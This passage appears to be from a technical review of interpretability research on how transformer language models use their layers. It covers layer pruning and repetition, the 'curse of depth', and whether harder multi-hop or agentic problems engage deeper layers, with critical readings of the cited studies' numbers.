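They also asked whether models trained to write long chains of thought use more layers for each token. On GSM8K, the cosine ratio was 0.61 to 0.67 in four such models, all trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, and 0.69 to 0.75 in ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same sizes. These results give no evidence that reasoning training makes the computation at each token deeper. Hu and colleagues attribute the better reasoning to the longer text.

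Released models differ in width and training as well as depth, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of depth. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers and kept the other settings the same. They replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as effective if the loss rose by more than 10%. By this count, the models had 12, 13, 15 and 18 effective layers, so the number grew while the share fell from 100% to 56%. The paper's text gives the 12-layer model's share as 75%, which doesn't match its table, but the share falls either way.

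This decline could mean that the same work is spread across more layers, since a layer that does less is less likely to pass a fixed 10% threshold. The added layers still lowered perplexity slightly, from 13.72 to 13.47.

Muhtar and colleagues also averaged the skipping score of Csordás and colleagues instead of taking its maximum, and the score fell as models got deeper. But their formula also divides the average by the square root of the number of layers, so going from 12 to 32 layers would lower the score by 39% even if the average effect of a skip stayed the same. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show that the pattern holds beyond a few extreme tokens.

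How much a model uses its upper layers depends partly on how developers build and train it. In Muhtar and colleagues' experiments, better use of the layers was associated with stronger weight decay, longer training texts and mixture-of-experts designs, which run only some of their feed-forward parts for each token. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports a similar benefit from starting with a shallow model and inserting layers in the middle during training.

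The pattern also appears in models of protein sequences. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, ran the skipping test on 26 of these models from seven families and found that late layers usually had little effect on other positions. This was often clearer in larger models, though not in the mixture-of-experts family ProGen3. In the ESM3 family, the layers with the least effect were mainly the earliest ones.

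## Removing and repeating layers

If later computation hardly depends on many of the upper layers, it might be possible to remove them permanently. Two groups tested this in 2024 and found that several models could lose a quarter or more of their layers with little change in their scores on multiple-choice tests. Later studies found that removing layers does much more damage when a model has to write a long answer.

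### Early pruning results

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for the block of $n$ consecutive layers that changes the direction of the hidden state least. They compared the last token's state before and after the block:

$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l\cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

The distance is 0 if the two states point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The researchers deleted the block with the smallest distance and fed its input directly to the layer after it. They then "healed" the model by fine-tuning it briefly on web text. The deeper layers usually changed the state least, apart from the last layer, which changed it a lot.

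MMLU scores stayed nearly flat until pruning removed a critical share of the layers, then dropped to chance (25%). That share was 45–55% in the Llama-2 family, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen family. The often-quoted result that half the layers can be removed therefore holds only for the Llama-2 family. After healing, the loss on web text rose smoothly as more layers were removed, even at the point where MMLU scores collapsed, so the two measure different kinds of damage.

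Llama-2-70B got worse at GSM8K and HellaSwag as soon as it lost any layers. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. To test whether these layers matter mainly when a model writes many tokens before answering, they had the pruned model write a chain of thought for MMLU questions, and accuracy again stayed flat at first. But the intact model scored only about 43% with a chain of thought, compared with 69% without one. Pruning may damage the chain without lowering accuracy much on a test where the chain doesn't help, so the flat accuracy is weak evidence about long reasoning.

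Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored each layer separately. Their measure, block influence, is

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_l\cdot h_{l+1}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+1}\|}\right]$$

where the average runs over texts and token positions. A low score means that the layer barely turns the hidden state, and ShortGPT deletes the layers with the lowest scores. If the state is (10, 0) and a layer adds (0, 2), the cosine is 0.98 and the score is 0.02. If the layer adds (5, 0) instead, the score is 0, even though the longer state makes every later addition count for relatively less.

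The effect of removing layers from Llama2-7B depended heavily on the test. After Men and colleagues deleted nine of its 32 layers, MMLU fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but the score for summarising news articles fell from 19.4 to 0.7. In a compressed version of the same model, removing nine layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8 but left MMLU essentially unchanged. The 13B model's summarising score fell less, from 23.5 to 17.6, when about a quarter of its layers were removed. Its MMLU score fell from 55.0 to 54.7 in the results table, though the introduction gives the score after removal as 52.2.

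Men and colleagues report that the pruned 7B model kept 86% of its average score over 13 tests. That figure overstates how much ability the model kept, because it includes tests on which even the intact model was close to guessing, so pruning could hardly lower the score. On one of these, a three-way choice about whether one sentence follows from another, the model scored 33.0 both before and after pruning.

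### Long reasoning after pruning

Neither study tested a model trained to reason at length. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) pruned two such models: Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and s1.1-7B, a 28-layer Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on 1,000 long solutions. They varied each model's thinking limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens and checked whether accuracy still rose with the limit, a property called test-time scaling.

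They used three pruning methods. ShortGPT removed layers from the middle, and a reverse-order method worked backwards from the next-to-last layer. LaCo, the third method, merges neighbouring layers by adding up the differences between their weights:

$$\theta_l^{*} = \theta_l + \sum_{k=1}^{m}(\theta_{l+k}-\theta_l)$$

When LaCo merges layer $l$ with only the next layer, this formula reduces to $\theta_{l+1}$, which is the same as deleting layer $l$.

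The four benchmarks gave different pictures:

- **MMLU.** Qwen3-8B's score fell only gradually as ShortGPT removed more layers.
- **MATH500** (500 competition problems). With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B still improved when it could think for longer. With two removed, its accuracy dropped sharply. In s1.1-7B, one missing layer already did substantial harm, and with two missing, extra thinking no longer helped.
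- **GPQA Diamond** (198 graduate-level science questions). Qwen3-8B with one layer removed came close to the intact model or slightly beat it, but scaling broke down with two removed. It nearly vanished in s1.1-7B with two removed.
- **AIME24** (30 harder competition problems). The accuracy of s1.1-7B fell almost to zero with two layers removed.

The paper's results section, which covers all three methods, reports that Qwen3-8B largely keeps its test-time scaling on AIME24 with one layer removed. The figures support this. With one layer removed, the model solved 35.2% of the problems with 512 thinking tokens and 44.8% with 8,192, compared with 7.8% and 14.8% with two removed. The introduction says instead that performance collapses after the loss of a single layer, but that statement rests on ShortGPT alone. The percentages are multiples of 1/270, which fits an average over 30 problems, three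 methods and three runs, so one method could still have done much worse than the others.

Wang and colleagues then tried to repair the models by fine-tuning. The table gives the results of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on the same 1,000 solutions. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent, first with one layer removed, then with two, at the best of five learning rates. For LaCo, the layer numbers are those the study lists as absorbed.

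| Model and method | Layers, in order | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ShortGPT | 20, 17 | 88.0 → 51.2 | 44.4 → 37.4 | 43.3 → 20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, reverse order | 34, 33 | 92.6 → 93.4 | 50.5 → 48.4 | 60.0 → 56.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, LaCo | 34, 29 | 93.4 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 40.4 | 26.7 → 16.7 |
| s1.1-7B, ShortGPT | 16, 17 | 60.8 → 51.2 | 33.8 → 30.8 | 10.0 → 3.3 |
| s1.1-7B, reverse order | 26, 25 | 44.6 → 13.2 | 29.2 → 27.3 | 3.3 → 3.3 |
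| s1.1-7B, LaCo | 22, 18 | 59.0 → 45.4 | 30.3 → 29.8 | 10.0 → 6.7 |

The two MATH500 figures of 51.2 are suspect. The study prints the same five scores for both models after ShortGPT removes two layers from each, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not restore test-time scaling after layers are removed. Training all the weights worked better than LoRA and raised some MATH500 results with two layers removed by up to 20 points, but the models stayed well below their original level. Fine-tuning s1.1-7B on ten thousand solutions from another data set helped more than using the original thousand, but the recovery was still partial.

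Qwen3-8B without layers 33 and 34 appears to be an exception, since after LoRA it did about as well as it did with only layer 34 removed. Its AIME24 score is unreliable because it ranged from 20.0% to 56.7% across learning rates, and the researchers picked the best rate using the same 30 problems. Its score of 93.4% on 500 problems is stronger evidence. How well a model recovers may depend on which layers were removed.

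The pruned models often got stuck in loops. On one AIME24 problem, s1.1-7B with one layer missing correctly found the prime number 17, then kept repeating a sentence about 17 dividing 83521 − 17. On a MATH500 problem, it kept returning to cases it had already ruled out. Penalising repeated words during generation didn't help and often lowered accuracy further. But mathematical writing has to repeat symbols, so the penalty could also hurt an intact model.

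Fine-tuning restored some outward signs of careful reasoning, but accuracy did not recover to the same extent. On AIME24, answers from the intact s1.1-7B contained an average of 2.2 self-checks, as counted by another language model. Removing one layer cut this average to between 0.4 and 0.9, and full fine-tuning raised it to between 2.0 and 2.3.

LaCo pruning did less harm when s1.1-7B could make up to 16 separate attempts at each AIME24 problem. The version with two LaCo merges sometimes outperformed the intact model at finding a correct answer, but ShortGPT and the reverse-order method also damaged this ability.

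### Likelihoods, written answers and critical layers

The benchmarks differ in subject and in how much a model has to write. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by scoring the same MMLU questions in different ways. The likelihood tests only require the model to give the right option a higher probability than the others, while the generation test requires it to write its answer. They removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The likelihood scores dropped mainly when an early layer was missing, but the generation scores also dropped substantially when a middle or deeper layer was missing.

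Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the deeper layers support multi-step reasoning and coherence. But the questions were the same, so a model that knew the answer could also fail the generation test by writing it in a form the scoring program can't parse. On GSM8K, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B lowered the score by more than 50 points in the worst cases. Layer 35 is the last layer, and Men and colleagues found that the last layer of Llama2-7B does work close to that of the output step. Removing its feed-forward block raised perplexity from 7.6 to 12.4, while removing its attention block raised it only to 7.7. A large drop from removing the last layer is therefore poor evidence that a reasoning step happens there.

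Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, tested whether later training changes which layers matter for mathematics. They used the base versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and three further-trained versions of each, one trained on instructions, one on a stronger model's solutions and one with rewards for correct answers. In each version, they set all the weights to zero in one layer at a time.

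In nearly every version, accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 dropped most when layer 23 of 28 was removed from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 of 32 from Llama. The largest losses were 60–80%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, removing any single layer beyond the earliest ones lowered accuracy by at most 10–30%. Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23, so its lower math accuracy wasn't simply a failure to produce text.

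The base versions already had these critical layers, so the layers must have become critical by the end of pretraining. Nepal and colleagues did not test earlier checkpoints, so their results don't show when this happened. Llama's critical layers are also near the middle of the stack, which doesn't fit a simple division between knowledge in shallow layers and reasoning in deep ones.

Damage to a model is more visible in long answers. If a damaged model gets 1% of its steps wrong and every step has to be right, it completes 95% of five-step answers correctly but only 13% of 200-step answers. This could explain much of the gap between mathematics and factual recall, but not why layer 23 matters so much more than other layers on the same problems. Keeping layer 23 is also not enough to preserve long reasoning. The long reasoning of s1.1-7B, a model from the same Qwen2.5 family, still broke down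 after pruning, even though none of Wang and colleagues' methods deletes its layer 23.

A layer's measured influence also depends on the text used. ShortGPT ranked layers 20, 17 and 21 of Qwen3-8B as the least important on passages from books, but layers 2, 3 and 1 on MATH500 problems. The ranking for Llama-3.1-8B barely changed.

The measure used to choose layers can matter as much. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) compared two tests of whether layers are redundant. One copies a layer's weights over another layer, and the other swaps the two layers' positions so that both still run. In Qwen3-8B, removing layers chosen by the copying test did several times more damage than removing layers chosen by the swapping test, but in Llama-3.1-8B the two tests did about equally well. Hidden-state similarity was a poor guide for Qwen3-8B. A standard measure of it picked layer 7, whose removal raised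 perplexity by 9.6%, while the swapping test picked layer 17, whose removal raised it by 2.5%. Garcia measured damage only by perplexity, which doesn't always reflect a loss of long reasoning.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) tested whether the change in a model's effective depth when one layer is removed could identify which layers to prune. Block influence ranked the layers better than this measure did.

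### The curse of depth

One explanation for weak late layers is that the residual stream grows until each new addition hardly changes it. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) credits Sun and colleagues with the name "curse of depth". They analysed how this growth affects the standard pre-norm design, in which each block normalises its input but adds its output to the stream unscaled.

Let $\sigma_l$ be the typical size of the numbers in the stream at layer $l$. Ignoring the difference between attention and feed-forward blocks, the update is roughly

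$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l/\sigma_l)$$

If we hold $\sigma_l$ fixed and make a small change to the input, the effect on the output is

$$\frac{\partial h_{l+1}}{\partial h_l} \approx I + \frac{1}{\sigma_l}f_l'$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. When $\sigma_l$ is 1, the layer can reshape the change considerably. When it is 50, the second term is 50 times smaller and the change passes through almost untouched. A very deep layer then comes close to copying its input.

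According to Men and colleagues, at the start of training the stream's expected squared length after $L$ layers lies between $(1 + L/2)d$ and $(1 + 3L/2)d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This matches the square-root growth in length described earlier.

Training can speed up this growth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that a layer can overwrite earlier content only if its output is about as long as the whole stream. If every layer added a vector as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the stream would grow 65,536-fold over 32 layers. Weight decay keeps most weights small, but a learned scaling factor in each normalisation step can still make the outputs longer, which makes it harder for the next layer to have an effect.

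Muhtar and colleagues confirmed that the variance of the final hidden states rises with depth in their models with 12 to 32 layers. This fits the theory, but a small change to the hidden state can still be important, as it is when GPT-2 predicts capital cities. The last layer is also among the least dispensable, though the theory predicts that it would be among the most.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers another explanation of why removing a single layer often hurts performance so little. It reports that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many similar layers each make a noisy version of the same improvement and their errors average out. If 32 layers contributed independent errors of equal size, removing one would raise the variance of the average by only about 3%. On this account, each layer is useful, but much of what it does duplicates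 nearby layers.

Developers have proposed several repairs. LayerNorm Scaling, from Sun and colleagues, shrinks the normalised input to layer $l$:

$$h_l' = \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_l)$$

This slows the growth of the stream, but it doesn't automatically give late layers more influence. Suppose each layer adds an independent vector of length 1 before scaling. Without scaling, the stream has length 5.7 at layer 32, and the new vector makes up 18% of it. If scaling divides the vector from layer $l$ by $\sqrt{l}$, the stream has length 2.0 and the new vector has length 0.18, or 9% of the stream. Any greater use of late layers would have to come from how training responds to the change.

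*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* describes the method as improving the contribution of the deeper layers. In its tests of models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, those that gained layers during training used their depth more than those trained at full depth from the start, even when both had LayerNorm Scaling.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) compared the repairs in models of up to 512 layers. With a shared learning rate, LayerNorm Scaling and Peri-Norm, which normalises both the input and the output of each block, got worse beyond 96 layers. Post-norm, an older design that normalises the stream after each addition, failed to train at 192 layers or more. Ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256 layers, so in this comparison extra layers still helped at the depths of most current models, despite the curse. The paper's own method had the lowest loss at every depth,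 even when each competitor used its best learning rate. The 512-layer results with the shared rate come from a single run per method. A lower loss also doesn't show that the late layers do a different kind of work.

*Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* replaces normalisation with a function that limits how large each block's input can get. The paper proves that, under suitable settings, the stream's variance stays lower than with LayerNorm Scaling. The proof is about stability and doesn't show how much the late layers contribute.

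### Running the same layers twice

A layer whose output resembles its input can often process its own output, so some models that still work with middle layers removed also work with those layers repeated. In a few cases, repeating layers improves the model. David Noel Ng reported in the blog post *LLM Neuroanatomy II* that duplicating seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B, with no further training, produced the top model on a public leaderboard in 2024. Ng then tried the same approach on the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B.

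The first search used 16 arithmetic questions and 16 questions about people's emotions. Repeating layers 24 to 34 raised the arithmetic score by 0.120 and the emotion score by 0.090, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Ng then retested 397 promising arrangements on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 emotional scenarios. The four arrangements with the best balance of score and size all repeated a single block between layers 26 and 34.

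| Repeated layers | Extra size | Arithmetic gain | Emotion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.6% | 0.018 | 0.095 |
| 31–33 | 4.7% | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| 30–34 | 7.8% | 0.028 | 0.098 |
| 26–33 | 12.5% | 0.028 | 0.101 |

The arithmetic gains equal about two or three questions out of 120. Ng chose the winners using the same questions that produced these scores, so some of the gain is probably luck. The arithmetic test contains only multiplications and roots, so it is weak evidence about long reasoning. Ng argues that the middle layers form circuits that have to run as a whole, but repeating layer 33 alone gave more than 90% of the best emotion gain in the table.

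Prompted by Ng's work, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*. They repeated or removed each block of consecutive layers in Qwen3-8B and measured accuracy on six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Repeating a block at layers 18–22 improved accuracy. Accuracy collapsed when a repeated or removed block spanned the boundary at layer 6, where the model's layer-by-layer predictions also changed abruptly. Removing layers beyond layer 25 made little difference. They describe this result, from one model and one benchmark, as preliminary.

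They then searched for a separate arrangement of skipped and repeated layers for each question, in six models. Combining skips and repeats corrected more wrong answers than either alone. But they counted an arrangement as successful if it produced the known correct answer, and with many attempts at a multiple-choice question, some will succeed by chance. Ten random guesses among ten options include the right one 65% of the time. Undoing one change in a successful arrangement also usually brought the error back, and on MMLU-Pro, success depended more on the answer's position than on its content.

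A practical system would have to choose the arrangement of layers without knowing the answer. An earlier study reported gains from a small network trained to do this. Westerhoff and colleagues found that those gains came from the model starting to follow the required answer format, and that one fixed arrangement for all questions did better. When their prompt already ensured the right format, the network always ranked the normal order of layers first.

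Results from other tests differ on which models benefit. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) found that repeating blocks in unmodified models gave modest but consistent gains across several benchmarks. *CircuitProbe* (2026) reports gains of 0.4% to 10.0% in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters but losses in models with 7 billion or more, which conflicts with Ng's results for much larger models. The choice of block may explain part of the conflict, because the best location varies between models. *CircuitProbe* cites layers 7–9 for Qwen2.5-32B and 12–14 for Devstral-24B, both much earlier than the layers that worked in Qwen3.5-27B.

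Whether repeating layers helps also depends on how the model was trained. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that repeating middle blocks consistently helped models whose developers had inserted layers during training. An ordinary model isn't trained to run its middle layers on their own output, so repeating them may fail only because the input is unfamiliar.

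## Whether harder problems use more layers

Repeating layers gives a model more steps of computation than it normally has. A model might also use its normal layers differently depending on the problem, solving easy problems in the early layers and using the later layers for hard ones. There are theoretical reasons to expect this, but the first experiments found no sign of it. A more tightly controlled study in 2026 found some evidence of it, mostly in larger models and in models trained on the task.

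### Steps that depend on earlier steps

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, before it can recall his wife, Yoko Ono. Researchers call each step a hop and the intermediate answer (here, John Lennon) the bridge entity. Within a single pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the second hop has to happen in a later layer than the first. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of multi-step reasoning, describes depth as the main limit on reasoning that a model doesn't write out.

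The number of layers doesn't always have to grow as fast as the number of steps. Suppose a text lists eight shuffles of five cups. Following the cups through one shuffle at a time takes eight steps. We could also merge the first shuffle with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. Repeating this leaves four shuffles, then two, then one, so three rounds are enough for eight shuffles, and ten are enough for 1,024.

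Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can work in this way on two kinds of problem. One is recognising regular languages, which amounts to tracking a system with a fixed number of possible states, like the cups. The other is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a route links two points in a network. For both, the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input size. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems in general for inputs of every length. To make up for a lack of layers, width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length.

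For a text of $n$ symbols, their construction for regular languages needs

$$4\lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 5$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 32-layer model could therefore handle 64 symbols, and an 80-layer model about 262,000. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding. For connectivity, 32 layers are enough for a network of 128 points, but the construction also needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, or about two million in this case. It also uses some attention heads that can look at later tokens, which ordinary language models don't have.

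Merrill and Sabharwal also trained models with 6 to 24 layers on a task like the cup shuffles, using 100 million sequences. Models needed about 4.8 more layers to handle twice as many shuffles with 95% accuracy. By their fitted line, a 12-layer model can handle about 55 shuffles and a 24-layer model about 310. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven shuffles.

These models learned only the task, so they show what depth makes possible but not how a general language model uses it. Any effect is also harder to detect because the number of rounds of merging grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from two steps to four may take only one more round, which a coarse measure could miss. Chains of facts are harder to shorten, because a model usually can't look up a performer's wife before identifying the performer.

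### A depth score and two null results

Csordás and colleagues tested whether harder problems shift work towards later layers. From their layer-skipping experiments, they gave each layer $l$ an importance $e_l$, based on how much skipping it changes what later layers add at later tokens. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

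If the importances in a four-layer model are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 1 = 2.0. If all four layers are equally important, it is 2.5.

The score did not rise with difficulty level in MATH, a set of competition math problems, or with the number of hops in MQuAKE, whose questions chain together up to four facts. The test used 20 random problems at each MATH level and 20 MQuAKE questions at each number of hops.

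They also tested individual prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. After a given layer, they replaced one token's hidden state with an average state, which removes what is specific to that token, and measured how much the answer changed. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network. If the model did later steps of the problem in later layers, the tokens needed for those steps would have stayed important through more layers, but they didn't. The result for a two-hop question was less clear.

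Hu and colleagues also found no consistent increase in effective depth with difficulty when they compared HellaSwag, GSM8K and the much harder AIME24. In Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, the cosine turns positive at layer 27 on HellaSwag and at layer 30 on both GSM8K and AIME24.

The depth score could miss some of the effect it is meant to detect. It counts only influence on later tokens, so it excludes a late layer's contribution when that layer completes the last hop at the current position, where late layers have most of their effect. The score is also a ratio, so it doesn't change if a hard problem makes every layer twice as important. And when a hard problem has a long written solution, most of the solution's tokens may be easy to predict one at a time.

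Models can learn to use more depth for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on generated maths problems. In replacement tests on four examples, all the models used more layers for deeper steps. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layers, especially when training didn't require the model to predict the text of the question. Fine-tuning a Llama model did not produce the effect in most examples, so pretraining may shape how a model uses its layers in ways that are hard to change later.

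### Family stories with one-word answers

Curth and colleagues designed their April 2026 study to keep all the reasoning within one pass. Each story links 2 to 10 family relations and contains no other details. In a story with two relations, for example, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister called Elizabeth, and the text ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The model must produce "daughter" as the next token. The researchers tested 29 pretrained models with about 120 million to 14 billion parameters, using 100 stories for each chain length.

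In every model, the combined probability of family relations under the logit lens was high from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. This happened earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

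Some of that difference could come from overall accuracy. If a model ends up at 80% on short chains and 20% on long ones, the short-chain curve will pass 10% first even if both rise over the same layers. Measuring when the final output settles can also mislead. On ten-hop stories, Phi-4-Reasoning lost most of its correct answers in the later layers and often produced a blank line instead, so this measure would often have tracked the blank line.

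The patching experiments don't depend on the logit lens. In longer stories, information about a relation generally moved from its own token to later tokens at an earlier layer. It also reached the final position earlier when the original stories contained only brothers and sisters, but not when the relations were more varied. The pretrained models seem to start combining relations earlier when the chain is longer, which leaves more layers for the rest of the work. Each result is based on at most 30 stories.

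Curth and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either applying LoRA to the attention blocks or training all the weights.

| | LoRA on attention | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| When the logit lens shows the answer | Similar depth for all chain lengths | Later for longer chains |
| Layers that combine relations across tokens | More for longer chains | More for longer chains, and more overall |
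| Stories of 11 to 15 hops, longer than in training | Still solved | Accuracy drops |
| General language ability | Kept | Lost |

Training all the weights gave the clearest evidence that the number of layers used varies with difficulty, but it also ruined the models for other purposes. With LoRA, the earliest layers still joined tokens into words and names, as they usually do, which left fewer layers for the new task. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully trained models failed on longer stories because they had no spare layers left. Overfitting could also explain the failure, since training went through the same 1,000 stories 20 times.

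These conclusions differ from the earlier null results partly because the experiments measured different things. Curth and colleagues looked at one answer token and knew how many relations it depended on. Hu and colleagues averaged over many answer tokens and compared question sets that differ in subject and style as well as difficulty. Csordás and colleagues measured influence on later tokens, which the family-story task does not have. A model could use more layers for a ten-hop answer than for a two-hop one and still show a constant depth score when it writes out a long solution. The family-story results support a limited form of adaptive depth in some pretrained models, but they cover only one narrow task.

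### Agents over many turns

An agent works over several turns, calling tools and reading the results before choosing its next step. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) tested whether models use more layers in later turns. Cui and Luo had a model write complete records of research, coding and table-processing tasks, then ran the layer-skipping test on them.

In the first turn of a coding task, skipping a middle or late layer of Qwen3-30B-Thinking had little effect on later predictions. By the fourth turn, skipping a layer between about 10 and 45 had a clear effect. The cosine between a layer's contribution and the residual stream also changed sign more often in the fifth turn than in the first. Cui and Luo conclude that agents use more and deeper layers as their reasoning becomes more complex.

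The design can't separate complexity from length, because the input grows with every turn. The score for dependence between layers is the largest effect found at any position, so it tends to rise with the length of the text. If each position had a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a large effect by chance alone, a text of 500 tokens would have a 39% chance of containing at least one, and a text of 5,000 tokens would have a 99% chance. Cui and Luo found the same pattern when Qwen3 processed records written by another model, Minimax, so it isn't limited to models reading their own writing, but it could still come from length.

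The study reports effective depth by type of task, not by turn, so those figures can't be compared across turns. In Qwen3, effective depth is 0.40 to 0.42 of total depth by the cosine measure and 0.92 to 0.98 by the logit lens measures. Researchers could test whether complexity has an effect apart from length by padding the first turn with irrelevant text until it is as long as the fourth. Without such a test, the study is weak evidence that agents think more deeply in later turns.

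### Second hops that start too late

If each hop needs its own layers, a model could fail because it finishes the first hop too late to complete the second. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this in six Llama and Pythia models, using questions like the one about the performer of "Imagine". They removed questions that a model could answer without the song title or without the word "performer", since the model might be relying on a shortcut.

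The researchers found the layer of each hop with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the state represents. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, John Lennon typically became readable at the last token of "Imagine" around layer 8, and Yoko Ono at the end of the prompt around layer 17. Information passed between the two positions mostly in the middle layers.

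Biran and colleagues then took questions that the models got wrong even though they could recall both facts separately. They suspected that the second hop started in upper layers that don't store the fact it needs. To test this, they used back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and continues the computation from there. This corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position.

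Those percentages are upper limits because the researchers counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. They acknowledge that a practical method would have to choose the pair in advance. Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, so its success doesn't prove that the upper layers lacked the fact. The evidence on timing is also mixed. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity became readable at layer 11.9 on average in failed questions and 8.9 in successful ones, but in two of the six models it became readable slightly earlier in failed questions.

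*Opening the Black Box* describes a later remedy, back-attention, which lets lower layers use what higher layers have computed at other positions. It substantially improved accuracy on multi-hop questions, as we would expect if models had been failing partly because they computed results in layers that were too late.

Longer chains don't always follow the same order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as in the earlier study. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the end of the prompt at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject of the question at layer 5.6. In GPT-J, the answer became readable at layer 9.5 on average, later than any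 of the three bridge entities, but only 42 four-hop questions were available.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models recall many related facts at once in the early layers, and that attention in deeper layers then selects the answer. Early recall could also be a guess from the wording of the question. They chose questions for which the model could recall every fact, but it may still have been able to answer some of them without using the whole chain. Disturbing the early-layer states near the end of the prompt hurt GPT-J's answers more than disturbing the subject did. In Llama 3 8B, disturbing the subject had the larger effect, so the stronger model seems to rely less on early guesses.

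### Models trained to reuse their layers

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, so a fact stored in that block is available on every pass. In principle, this removes the difficulty with late second hops. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) studies small looped models that Kohli and colleagues trained to follow chains of stored facts.

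The bridge entities became readable to a probe in the order they appear in the chain. A model trained with a varying number of passes reached 80% accuracy on six-hop chains after two passes and on twelve-hop chains after five, so longer chains needed more depth. In a model trained with six passes, the researchers replaced the part of a hidden state that represented one bridge entity. The later entities and the final answer changed to match the replacement, which shows that the model was using these intermediate results. When the replacement came from another chain that had reached the same entity by a different relation, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases.

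The depth where information becomes readable can be greater than the depth it requires, as a separate experiment on single facts suggests. Massoli and colleagues trained looped models on facts about invented people. In models with eight passes, the facts became almost fully readable after about half the passes when there were 20,000 people, but only after 84% when there were 100,000. When training rewarded a correct answer after every pass, nearly all the information was readable after the first. The delay came from the original training, which did not reward earlier answers.

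### Moving steps into written tokens

A chain of thought gives an ordinary model a similar way to reuse its layers. Once the model writes an intermediate result, that result enters at the first layer, and the next step can use all the layers. If a model could do only three dependent steps per pass, it could still solve a twelve-step problem by writing a result after every third step. Later steps would then depend on written tokens instead of on deeper layers.

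Writing out reasoning steps has drawbacks. A token carries less information than a hidden state, and Csordás and colleagues note that models may not learn to write steps that people usually leave out. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a logarithmic number of written steps isn't enough for the problems that a logarithmic number of layers can solve. In theory, adding layers is the more efficient way to add computation for these problems.

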